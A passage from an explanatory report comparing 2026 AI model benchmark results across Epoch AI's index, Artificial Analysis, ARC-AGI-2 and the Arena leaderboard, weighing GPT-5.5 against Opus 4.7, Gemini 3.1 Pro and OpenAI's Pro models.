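| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 154.1 to 157.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 152.5 to 157.1 |

Epoch AI agrees with Artificial Analysis that GPT-5.5 was ahead of all three rivals. The intervals overlap, but if the errors are independent, there is about a 97% chance that GPT-5.5 is stronger than Gemini, 93% that it is stronger than Opus 4.7, and 87% that it is stronger than GPT-5.4. The two indices differ on Opus 4.8, which Epoch AI places behind GPT-5.5 by a gap small enough to be noise.

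Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models improve by 14 points a year on this scale. At that rate, GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 equals about ten weeks of progress and its lead over Gemini about fifteen. GPT-5.5 came out seven weeks after GPT-5.4 and scored 2.2 points higher, close to the 1.9 points expected from the trend. It was therefore an ordinary improvement for OpenAI, released when its competitors were a little behind.

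OpenAI's own Pro models complicate the claim that GPT-5.5 was the leading model. GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, has an Epoch score of 158.6, almost the same as GPT-5.5's, and GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.7. Doroshenko's combined rating had GPT-5.4 Pro one place above GPT-5.5 on release day. Neither Pro model was above GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis's index, most likely because the firm hadn't run the full set of tests on them.

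Doroshenko's rating puts GPT-5.5 ahead of Opus 4.7 and Gemini even at medium effort. It also puts medium effort one place above high, which is hard to believe and suggests that small gaps in this rating mean little. The rating relies partly on Artificial Analysis's results, so its agreement with them isn't independent evidence.

### Visual puzzles and human votes

ARC-AGI-2 tests whether a model can work out a hidden rule from a few examples, a skill that the April index hardly tested. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by continuing a pattern or moving the largest shape to a corner. The model then has to apply the rule to a new grid. Knowledge is of little help, and the answer is either right or wrong.

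GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% at xhigh effort, the second-best of the 144 results that Doroshenko lists. AI Updates gives 77.1% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but the results listed beside it are for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so this one probably is too. If so, GPT-5.5 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by about eight points on a test that uses no judge model and includes no office work. By August, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92%, according to Green Flag Digital's *August 2026* (2026).

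Human voters disagreed with the index. On the Arena leaderboard, a person types a request, sees the work of two unnamed models side by side and picks the better one. These votes determine the models' Elo ratings. Opus 4.7 led the Arena's coding board with a rating of 1567 until Claude Fable 5 overtook it in June, according to Doroshenko. GPT-5.5 had been out for seven weeks by then and had not passed Opus 4.7.

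The Arena result contrasts sharply with Terminal-Bench Hard, where GPT-5.5 had its largest advantage over Opus 4.7 in index points. A voter comparing two versions of a web page can judge which one looks better and seems to work, but will rarely find a fault that appears only in unusual cases. Terminal-Bench's scripts check for such faults and ignore appearance. Anthropic's models have long been strong in presentation, as human graders had already noticed in OpenAI's study of office work. The Arena result may be more useful to someone who builds pages for people to look at.

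By November 2026, newer models had long since overtaken GPT-5.5, but OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the index.
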